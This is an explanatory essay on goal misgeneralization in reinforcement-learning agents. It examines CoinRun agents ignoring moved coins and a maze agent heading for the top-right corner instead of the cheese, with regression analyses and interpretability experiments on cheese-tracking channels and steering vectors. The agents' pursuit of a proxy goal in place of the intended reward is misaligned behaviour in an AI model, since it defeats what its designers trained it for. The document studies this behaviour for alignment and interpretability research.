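### Why the actor and the critic can disagree

The critic has to estimate how much reward is coming and how soon, while the actor only has to choose a good action. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the difference with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. The levels begin in essentially the same situation, apart from colours and backgrounds. The correct action is the same in both, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.999, the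 starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. To predict that difference, the critic has to use something specific to each level, such as the background, which is useless for choosing an action.

In CoinRun, the end wall comes into view when the reward is only a few steps away, so detecting it helps the critic predict the reward. It helps the actor less, because moving right was already the best choice in most places and remains so once the wall is visible. The critic could have used the coin in the same way, but the wall predicts the reward just as well.

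Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what information the actor and critic each retain when they have separate networks. They trained agents with PPO on Procgen and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's held 35% more. The actor's network also held 23% more information about which action had been taken between two successive images, while the critic's held 48% less. The networks specialized only partly, since both held more information about value than the shared network did.

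Garcin and colleagues also define an optimal representation as the smallest one that loses no performance. In their example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line, the actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. By the same reasoning, an actor on ordinary CoinRun levels only needs to distinguish situations that require different buttons. If running right and jumping obstacles always leads to the coin, the actor doesn't need to represent the coin.

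The CoinRun agents do share most of their network between actor and critic, but sharing doesn't force the two to agree. In Hilton's network, both read from the same last hidden layer of 512 units. The final layer has one output for the value and nine for the actions, each with its own weights. If z is the score for an action, the actor converts the scores into probabilities by

p(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

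where b runs over all nine actions. Suppose a coin adds the same amount to every score. The added amount cancels out and the probabilities don't change, while the coin can still raise the value through the critic's separate weights. Nobody has shown that the network works exactly this way, but it shows that information in a shared layer can affect the critic's output and have no effect on the agent's actions.

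The coin detector may have formed because of the critic. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy, while the critic's is denser and helps a shared network learn useful features. They cite experiments in which simply giving the actor and the critic separate networks made training on Procgen much worse. A detector that helped predict the reward could therefore have formed in the shared layers without the actor depending on it.

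During training, the advantages would normally push the two parts towards agreement. If the critic's estimate fell from 9.5 to 8 as the agent walked through the wall, the immediate term in the advantage would be 0.999 × 8 − 9.5, or about −1.5, and learning would make that step less likely. But the agent could not take that step in ordinary levels, and the test came after learning had stopped, so training did not remove the disagreement.

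Koch and colleagues point out that this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. Even if we found that the critic valued coins wherever they were, the actor could still have learned to run right.

### What a coin detector implies about pursuit

Finding a coin feature shows that some layer of the network contains information about coins, at least in the kind of image where researchers found the feature. The agent may not act on this information. Hilton's network had a coin feature and a buzzsaw feature in the same layer, both found by the same method. Deleting the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws, so that feature guides behaviour. There is no comparable result for the coin feature, and the agent tends to run past coins that have been moved, which suggests that the coin feature has little influence on its route.

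A later study of another Procgen game shows that information can be present in one part of a network and absent from another. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines an agent with a small network modelled on Hilton's. The agent plays Heist, where it collects keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. Simple classifiers trained on the network's fourth convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. On the last layer, accuracy fell to 20.4%, no better than chance. Classifiers for the direction of movement were most accurate, at 67.3%, on a layer between the two.

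In Heist, however, the information did affect what the agent pursued. When the researchers set the activations to zero everywhere except around one object, the agent reliably went to that object, even though every path was still open. A classifier's high accuracy couldn't have shown this, since it would be equally high if later layers ignored the information. To run an equivalent test in CoinRun, researchers would delete the coin feature, or place a false one in the layer, on levels where the coin has been moved, and check whether the agent changed its route.

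What an agent intends can also be settled without looking for a coin feature. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test in which an outcome counts as intended only if the agent would adapt its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent would still go to the end of the level if the coin were guaranteed, so on this test it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does intend to get it, because it doesn't carry on to the end when a coin is right in front of it, though both agents could contain equally good coin detectors.

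Even if researchers can't find a clean coin feature, the agent might still be pursuing coins through parts of the network that they haven't identified. Similarly, the agent still avoided many buzzsaws after Hilton's edit removed the feature that was supposed to detect them. The main evidence against coin-seeking is therefore what agents do when the coin moves or becomes invisible. In the maze network, some channels do track the cheese, and researchers have edited them and watched what the mouse does.

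## When the maze agent chooses the cheese and when the corner

Only some of the maze agents ignore the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained one mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner (n = 1), and it went to the corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. Another mouse, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares (n = 5), usually gets the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested it in mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

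The maze figure is more informative than the 59% of moved coins that a CoinRun agent collected, because many of those coins lay in the agent's way. It leaves out mazes where the cheese is on the way to the corner, so a mouse that only ever went to the corner would have scored close to zero.

The n = 5 mouse doesn't always end up at the cheese or the corner. In one of Mini and colleagues' example mazes, it heads for the right-hand side and settles far below the corner. Their statistics record only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the other 28.6% of runs include some that ended at neither place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a later study in which maze agents chose between two objects, counted such runs separately. It recorded whether the agent reached the first object, the second, or neither within 200 steps. Without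 a similar count for the n = 5 mouse, 28.6% is an upper limit on how often it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

### Mazes that force a choice

The mouse's paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start along the same route. The decision square is the square where they split. If the cheese lies on the path to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it was heading for.

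Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 maze seeds at random from the numbers up to a million and ran the mouse once in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, since the latter wouldn't test behaviour outside the training region. This left 5,239 runs. In a companion post, however, Peli, who did the team's statistics, gives 5,239 as the number left after discarding only the mazes without a decision square. If the 5,239 runs include mazes with the cheese inside the training region, where the mouse almost always gets it, the success rate outside the region is somewhat lower than 71.4%.

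In training, the mouse nearly always faced this choice close to the corner, at a decision square inside the 5 × 5 region. It could then learn to turn towards cheese that was near both itself and the corner. In the test mazes, the decision square can be near the start, with the cheese several turns away in the opposite direction from the corner, and training did not determine what the mouse should do there.

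### Predicting the choice

After watching videos of the mouse, the team suspected that it was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the mouse or to the corner. They turned this into eleven measures of distance. Ten of them are five distances, each measured both in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths. The five distances are from the cheese to the decision square, the corner square and the 5 × 5 region, and from the decision square to the corner square and the region. The eleventh measure is the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the whole 25 × 25 game board, whatever the size of the maze drawn on it.

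They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measure of the maze, and each β is a coefficient that the method fits to the data. A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse gets the cheese less often as that distance grows. The team used ℓ₁ regularization, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and pushes the coefficients of unhelpful measures to exactly zero. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes and checked its predictions on the remaining 20%, repeating this with different random splits.

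Always predicting "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so a useful measure has to beat that. Six of the eleven measures did so on their own, and all six involve the distance from the cheese to something else. The four distances from the decision square to the corner or the region did slightly worse than always predicting "cheese". The position of the cheese on the game board also did slightly worse, at 71.3%, but the straight-line distance from the cheese to the maze's own corner gave 77.3%. These two measures differ in small mazes, so the comparison suggests that the corner of the maze matters, rather than a fixed place on the screen.

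Another small test suggests that the maze agent heads for a place rather than habitually pressing one button. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%, which could have been a simple preference for going up. They then drew a maze in which the agent could go up, or go left to get closer to the goal, and it went left with a probability of 96%. This was only one maze. The CoinRun agent, which walked through the end wall and kept going, has not clearly passed a test of this kind.

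Mini and colleagues' regression on all six useful measures predicted 84.1% of outcomes correctly. The coefficients of three measures kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits, and a regression on those three alone predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
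| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The regression's intercept, β₀, is 1.355. Raising accuracy from 71.4% to 82.4% removes a little over a third of the errors. Some errors should remain, because the mouse picks its actions at random from the network's probabilities and the team ran it only once in each maze. If the mouse gets the cheese four times out of five in some maze, even a perfect model of the network will wrongly predict a single run there one time in five.

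### A worked prediction

The coefficients can't apply to distances counted in squares. If the cheese is 5 squares from the corner and right next to the decision square, which ought to be an easy case, then z = 1.355 − 1.405 × 5 − 0.577 − 0.516, or about −6.8, and the predicted chance of getting the cheese is about 0.1%. The predicted chance would be even lower in other mazes with the cheese outside the training region, yet the mouse got the cheese in most of them.

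The numbers make sense if the distances were standardized, meaning that each is expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. In a maze where all three distances are average, every x is 0 and z is just the intercept:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.355)) ≈ 0.80

If the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner than average and the other two distances stay the same, z = 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05, and the probability falls to about 49%. If the cheese is one standard deviation closer than average, the probability is about 94%.

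The standardized reading is very probably right, because it matches the overall success rate. The curve flattens near 100%, so unfavourable distances lower the probability by more than favourable ones raise it. This makes the average probability over all mazes lower than the probability in an average maze. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, with the correlation between them that the team reports, the formula gives an average of about 71%, which agrees with the 71.4% observed.

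The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have smaller coefficients, but they tend to increase together. If both are one standard deviation above average, z falls by 1.093 and the agent has about a 57% chance of getting the cheese. Their combined effect is nearly as large as that of the distance from the corner.

### Why straight-line distance is surprising

A reward-seeking agent has reason to care how many steps away the cheese is, because discounting makes later rewards worth less. But with γ at 0.999, another 20 steps lower the value of a 10-point reward by only about 0.2 points. The corner gives no reward without the cheese, so an agent that maximized reward would fetch the cheese in every maze.

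Straight-line distance shouldn't affect the choice of an agent that considers only the length of the route. Suppose the cheese is 12 steps away in two mazes. In one, the path doubles back and the cheese is just behind a wall. In the other, the path is nearly straight. The reward arrives equally late in both. Every image shows the whole maze, so the mouse doesn't need to get close to notice the cheese. If the mouse still goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is just behind the wall, its choice depends on how the maze looks and not only on the length of the route.

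Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese makes the network more likely to pursue it. This is plausible for a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. Cheese just behind a wall is close in the picture even when the path to it is long. But the statistical evidence for an effect of visual distance is weaker than for the other two distances.

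The difficulty is that the two distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When predictors are that similar, a regression can't tell precisely how much of the effect belongs to each. The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. The team treats a value above 4 as a warning sign. In the regression on three distances, the two distances to the cheese have values of 4.64 and 4.66, so the uncertainty in each coefficient is more than twice what it would be without the overlap. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a value of 1.05, which means almost no overlap. In the regression on all six measures the problem was much worse. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5 × 5 region had values of about 108, because they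 are nearly the same measurement.

The team checked whether the signs of the regression coefficients changed with the set of predictors. Mini and colleagues ran 200 regressions on random subsets of the six measures and report that the coefficients for the three chosen distances never changed sign. Peli reports a few sign changes for the distance from the cheese to the corner and none for the other two. For the regression on all six measures, Mini and colleagues' paper gives the straight-line distance to the cheese a coefficient of +0.523, while Peli's post gives −0.523. The negative value fits the claim that this sign was stable, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign.

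A stable sign doesn't show that both distances to the cheese matter. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of 5,239 mazes. When Peli repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving it out didn't lower accuracy. Logistic regression also assumes that every additional step changes z by the same amount. If the effect of a step actually varies, including the straight-line distance could partly correct for that, even if the network doesn't respond to straight-line distance.

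### From correlation to cause

Editing mazes by hand gives better evidence, because the team could change one distance and hold the others fixed. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese and kept both straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They had also changed the mouse's choice many times, though informally, by changing how far the cheese was from the corner. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and Peli describes the results as mixed and limited.

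For these edits, the team measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese, not whether the mouse eventually got there. The main statistics use eventual success, which mixes the mouse's choice with failures along the way. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese every time but has a 2% chance at each step of wandering off for good. It would reach cheese 5 steps away about 90% of the time and cheese 20 steps away about 67% of the time. A regression on success would show a strong effect of path length, even though path length had no effect on the choice. The edited mazes show that path length does affect the choice, but part of the −0.577 could still come from failures along the way.

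Mini and colleagues are strongly confident that the number of steps influences the mouse's decision. They suspect that straight-line distance to the cheese does too, but are less sure. Peli calls the evidence for the distance effect weak but suggestive, and says that Turner, the project's supervisor, would no longer make it a headline result. They all warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

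Maze size is another possible confounder, and it wasn't among the eleven measures. Cheese can be 20 squares from the corner only in a large maze, so some of the effect attributed to distance from the corner might come from something else about large mazes, such as their longer routes. The edited mazes are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

The mouse's choices are predictable to some extent, and Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that it pursues different goals in different mazes. Predictability rules out a mouse that chooses between the cheese and the corner at random with the same odds in every maze, but it doesn't require two goals that switch on and off. Peli describes a single fixed objective that might produce the two best-supported effects. Under this objective, the mouse gets more value on each turn the closer it is to the corner, gets a constant value for being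 on the cheese's square, discounts future value, and doesn't know that touching the cheese ends the episode. Peli doubts that this would predict the mouse's choices well in detail, but nobody on the team had tested it.

Accuracy rose to 84.5% when Peli added two more measures, one of which was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region. The coefficient for this distance was +1.239, so the mouse got the cheese more often when the region was further away. Peli discarded the measure and treats the result as an artifact, because the sign reverses when the measure is used alone and matches no intuitive mechanism. But a mouse that weighed two destinations by their distance would also get the cheese more often when the corner was further away. The predictors overlap too much for the regression to show which explanation is right.

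Single mazes are even less conclusive. Trim and Grayston placed a mouse at equal distances from the cheese and the corner, and it first moved towards the corner. They wondered whether it was going to the corner in order to reach the cheese. But when they started it in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This counts against that explanation and fits the finding that cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less, even when the mouse has already reached the corner.

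### Networks with other training regions

Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on the networks that had trained with other regions, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2, because those mice did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. That leaves thirteen networks:

| n | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line |
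|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
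| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner and the number of steps to the cheese both have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is negative in only nine networks (and close to zero in two of those), exactly zero in three, and positive in one.

Because the two distances to the cheese overlap, the regression has trouble separating their effects, as the n = 5 row shows. In the main analysis of the same network, steps had a coefficient of −0.577 and straight-line distance −0.516. With the smaller set of mazes, they are −0.348 and −0.745. The order has reversed, but both pairs add up to −1.093, so the total effect of closeness to the cheese is the same and only its division between the two distances has changed. The −0.745 is therefore poor evidence that the n = 5 network depends heavily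 on straight-line distance, and the zeros in other rows are poor evidence that those networks ignore it.

The corner's coefficient shows no trend toward zero as the training region grows. It is −1.935 for n = 3 and −1.726 for n = 15. The n = 15 result is surprising because, in mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares, that network had trained with the cheese anywhere. In the discussion below Peli's post, a team member reports that even this mouse sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

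The coefficients describe how each mouse's success varies from maze to maze. They don't measure how often it gets the cheese overall, which rises as the region grows. A mouse that reached the cheese in 95% of mazes could have the same coefficient for distance from the corner as one that reached it in 70%, if its failures were concentrated in mazes where the cheese was far from the corner.

The table also has only one network for each n, so a difference between two rows might come from the training run rather than the size of the region. The same team member says Ulisse Mini retrained networks with the same architecture and saw similar behaviour. That makes it less likely that the mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show how much the coefficients would vary between runs.

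## How the maze network represents the cheese

The n = 5 mouse's network can probably detect cheese outside the training region, so a detection failure is unlikely to be why the mouse goes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels have a spot of positive activation where the cheese is, even when the cheese is far from the corner.

### Channel 55 and ten others

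The network consists of three large blocks. Each one applies a convolution, shrinks the resulting grids by keeping only the largest activation in each small window, and then applies two residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input. The 11 channels are in the output of the first residual block in the second large block.

The team worked most with channel 55. Its activations are around 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly around −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive spot moves with the cheese. The team found the other ten channels by looking through all 128.

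A spot that follows the cheese isn't strong evidence on its own. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so any filter that responds to the cheese's colour will produce a spot that moves with the cheese. This could happen even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

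The cheese is also very easy to detect. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a maze agent with a different kind of convolutional layer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take one layer's activations as input, to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese at all.

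They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of cheese mazes a probe finds with the share of its cheese predictions that are right. The scores were at least 99.88% at the output of every residual block. But the score was already 99.88% after the first convolution, when the network has hardly processed the image. As with the classifiers in Heist, a high score doesn't show whether later layers use the information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what the mouse does.

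### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues used activation resampling, which replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another. Suppose maze A has its cheese at the bottom left. The researchers run the network on another maze, B, and save the activations of the 11 channels. They then run the network on A, but overwrite the 11 channels at this layer with the saved values. The other 117 channels keep their values from A, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

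The idea comes from causal scrubbing, a method for testing a hypothesis about what a part of a network computes. If that part depends only on certain features of the input, activations from any other input with the same features should work just as well. Here the hypothesis was that the 11 channels affect the mouse's actions only by conveying where the cheese is in the image. If so, B's walls shouldn't matter as long as its cheese is in the same position as A's. If B's cheese is somewhere else, the mouse should act as though its cheese were there.

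The team tried this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when B's cheese was in a different position and in 11% when the position matched. That is about 80 mazes against 22, far too large a difference to be due to chance. The walls differed in both conditions, so the cheese's position must account for the gap. But the action still changed in some mazes when the position matched, so the channels also carry something else that weakly affects the mouse.

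The 40% measures how often the most likely action changed, not how often these channels matter. If the mouse was going to the corner anyway, moving the cheese signal from one distant place to another may not change its choice. The new position can also be in the same direction as the old one. A fall in the most likely action's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't count, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can. We can't tell how much of the cheese's influence passes through the 11 channels without knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the most likely action.

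After the swap, when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to where that cheese would have been. When they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead. The mouse responds to real cheese in much the same way, so it treats a swapped-in location like a real one.

### A weaker result over the whole maze

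The team also measured the effect of resampling at every free square, not just the decision square. They computed how much probability moved between actions at each square, then averaged this over all the squares in each of 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated the test with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
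|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made little difference for the control channels and a clearer difference for the cheese-tracking ones. But swapping the cheese-tracking channels between mazes with cheese in the same position still changed the probabilities by 0.88%, which is more than for the control channels and about 70% of the change with cheese in a random position. If these channels carried only the cheese's position, the swap should have changed almost nothing, so the strict version of the hypothesis is wrong. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate.

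Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that affect the actions more than most, so that any swap would have a larger effect. Figures for single channels fit this. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with cheese in the same position and 0.31% with cheese in a random position. For channel 52, which isn't one of the 11, both figures were 0.06%. Their choice of channels could explain why 0.88% is higher than the control's 0.60%, but not why it isn't close to zero. Swapping a channel that carries only the cheese's position should have no effect if that position hasn't changed, however much the channel influences the actions.

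The average can also hide important changes. Most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has only one sensible way to go. Suppose a maze has 300 free squares, and a swap completely reverses the mouse's choice at the decision square but changes nothing anywhere else. The average change is only about 0.3%, even though the mouse ends up in a different place. A reader of Mini and colleagues' post made a similar point and suggested giving more weight to the squares the mouse is likely to visit.

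The small percentages are therefore compatible with a large effect on where the mouse goes, and the decision-square test is more useful for judging that effect. The whole-maze test adds further evidence that these channels don't only represent where the cheese is.

### Moving the mouse by changing one number

If later layers use the spot in channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false spot should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 and letting the rest of the network run. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. Each cell of the grid covers more than one square of the maze, so an edit can indicate an area but not always an exact square.

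The edit works best near the route from the start to the top-right corner. In some mazes, it doesn't change the mouse's most likely path. A reader asked how often such edits could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes. Mini and colleagues guessed roughly 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, editing around 11 activations, but they hadn't measured it.

For a more careful measurement, the team used the normalized path probability. If aᵢ is the move from square sᵢ along the shortest path from the start, s₀, to a target square, sₜ, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives that move, then

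P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Suppose the target is three steps away and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.216, so the mouse has a 21.6% chance of making all three moves in a row. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. Three moves with a probability of 0.6 each would have the same product.

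Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable. If each move has a probability of 0.6, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of following a ten-move path without a detour or a pause, so a distant target would score low just because it takes more moves to reach. The normalized figure is 0.6 for any such path, regardless of length.

The team removed the cheese, made each free square the target in turn, and averaged the results. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

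These averages are probabilities for single moves, not rates of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would go straight to the target about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time, so a small increase in the average can double the chance of a direct trip. A mouse that pauses or takes a wrong turn may still arrive later, but this measure doesn't count indirect trips.

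The averages also include squares on the way to the corner, which the mouse would probably have visited without any edit. Mini and colleagues therefore compared the edited network with the original at different distances from the route to the corner, this time editing seven of the channels. The normalized path probability fell from about 0.9 for squares on the route to below 0.3 for those 25 steps away, but the edit raised it at every distance. The edit makes the mouse more likely to go to the target, but often not by enough to overcome its tendency to go to the top right.

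The value of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal activation at the cheese. The team chose it by trying different values in one maze. An edit this large can control a network through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found an extreme case of this in two language models. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activations, and vectors of natural size had little effect. They conclude that a successful edit needn't recreate the activation that the network would normally use. So although the +5.5 edit shows that channel 55 can redirect the mouse, it is weaker evidence about what the channel does in ordinary play.

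Resampling avoids this problem because the swapped activations come from real mazes and have their normal strength. The edit to all 11 channels is also less extreme, since it uses only +1.0 in each. The edit to channel 55 may have had to be so large partly because the other ten channels still had no spot at the target.

The team also tested whether channel 55's negative activations matter by setting every value in its grid to −0.2, except for one large positive value at the target. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, whose positive activation had been erased. The positive value therefore seems to account for most of the channel's effect on where the mouse goes. This makes sense because the next residual block starts by setting negative values to zero, although they can still reach later layers through the connection that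 skips the block.

### Why real cheese still works better

Placing real cheese on the target square raised the normalized path probability more than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that don't depend on the 11 channels. This is plausible, because they chose the channels by eye and could easily have missed one that represented the cheese's position with a faint or spread-out pattern.

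The edits also imitate cheese only crudely. Real cheese can change several neighbouring activations in a channel, and by different amounts in different channels. The edit changes one activation in each channel and sets them all to the same value. The edit could therefore have a weaker effect than real cheese even if the 11 channels carried all the information about the cheese.

One could separate these explanations by placing real cheese at the target, recording the activations of the 11 channels, and copying them into a run on the same maze without cheese. If the mouse was still less likely to go to the target than with real cheese, the rest of the cheese's influence would have to pass through other channels.

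The 11 channels have overlapping functions but aren't interchangeable. When the team set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened only slightly. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels feed computations that each make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

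### The cheese vector

Before they found channel 55, the team had already made the mouse ignore cheese by subtracting a steering vector, which they called the cheese vector. They ran the network twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without it, and took the difference in activations at the layer with the 11 channels:

v = A(maze with cheese, mouse at start) − A(same maze without cheese, mouse at start)

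Here A stands for all the activations at that layer. As the mouse moved through the maze, they added αv to the activations at every step. With α = −1, this subtracts the vector. They didn't recompute v when the mouse moved. (They also made a vector for the top-right corner in a similar way.)

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse became much more likely to turn towards the corner, and the probability of other actions hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work just by disrupting the network.

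When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the vector removes the difference that the cheese makes to the activations. The later layers then receive exactly what they would if the maze had no cheese. This is no longer guaranteed once the mouse has moved, because the vector still comes from an image with the mouse at the start.

The subtraction still works in most places, probably because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the image. Mini and colleagues calculate that cheese in the top-left corner can affect only a 5 × 5 block of a channel's 256 activations, while cheese in the middle can affect a 10 × 10 block. If an activation depends on an area that contains the cheese but not the mouse, the cheese's contribution doesn't depend on where the mouse is, so the subtraction removes it exactly. Errors can arise only in activations that depend on both the cheese and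 the mouse, so they should be most common when the two are close together.

Mini and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. They subtracted the cheese vector in one mouse and compared it with an unmodified mouse in the same maze without cheese. The two behaved almost identically in a 13 × 13 maze and a 23 × 23 maze, but differently in a 5 × 5 maze, where the mouse is never far from the cheese. These are only three mazes, though, and other things about the small one could explain the difference.

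Adding the cheese vector had no noticeable effect. This suggests that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, rather than a general motivation to get cheese, as the team had first thought. Adding a general motivation should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. If the vector instead marks where the cheese is, subtracting it would hide the cheese, but adding it would only strengthen a signal that is already clear and give the later layers no new information.

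A ceiling on the probabilities is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The median probability of turning towards the cheese was already 0.81, but the mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner, so the probability could have risen in some mazes. The team also tried other values of α, which made no appreciable difference.

A vector from one maze generally worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as expected if the vector marks cheese at a particular place. For example, one vector did nothing in a maze with cheese elsewhere, but worked in a maze that had different walls and cheese in the same position. Two squares is a little more than one cell of the 16 × 16 grid, so with a larger shift the subtraction probably misses most of the spot. The team judged these transfers by looking at individual mazes and didn't calculate a success rate.

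One reader of Mini and colleagues' post proposed using the same method to find where the network starts to plan. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would just delete it from the picture, and the reader expected the same effect at later layers that mainly identified what was in the picture. If researchers repeated the subtraction at each layer, the first layer where it failed would suggest that the network had started to choose its moves.

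### Cheese that the mouse detects but doesn't pursue

When the mouse goes to the corner, its network usually still represents where the cheese is. Channel 55 is active at the cheese's location whether the cheese is near the corner or far from it. Swapping in a cheese location near the corner attracts the mouse to that location, while swapping in one far from the corner usually doesn't, even though the same channels carry both signals. Strengthening the signal from real cheese doesn't help the mouse reach it either. These results are hard to explain if the mouse goes to the corner because it can't see the cheese.

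Detection may still fail in some mazes. Nobody has counted how often the 11 channels correctly mark the cheese in runs where the mouse doesn't reach it, and in at least a few mazes the signal might be too weak for later layers to use.

The maze network may differ in this respect from Hilton's CoinRun network, whose coin feature might work only at the end of a level. The n = 5 mouse trained with cheese on many different squares, so a detector that didn't depend on the surroundings would have been more useful to it.

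Other networks also represent the location of an object separately from the movement they will make. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a robot model whose middle layers represent where each object is, while a later part represents where the arm should move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Some of its channels represent future moves, so a high activation at a location means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction.

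In the maze network, too, something between the cheese's location and the choice of action must favour the top-right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* finds that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate which way to go, often the way to that corner when the cheese is outside the training region.

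## How the corner competes with the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the n = 5 network, 11 channels track the location of the cheese, but researchers haven't found comparable channels for the top-right corner. The evidence for the corner is indirect. It comes from where the mouse goes when there is no cheese, from an edit that draws the mouse more strongly to the corner, and from channels near the output that favour one direction of movement.

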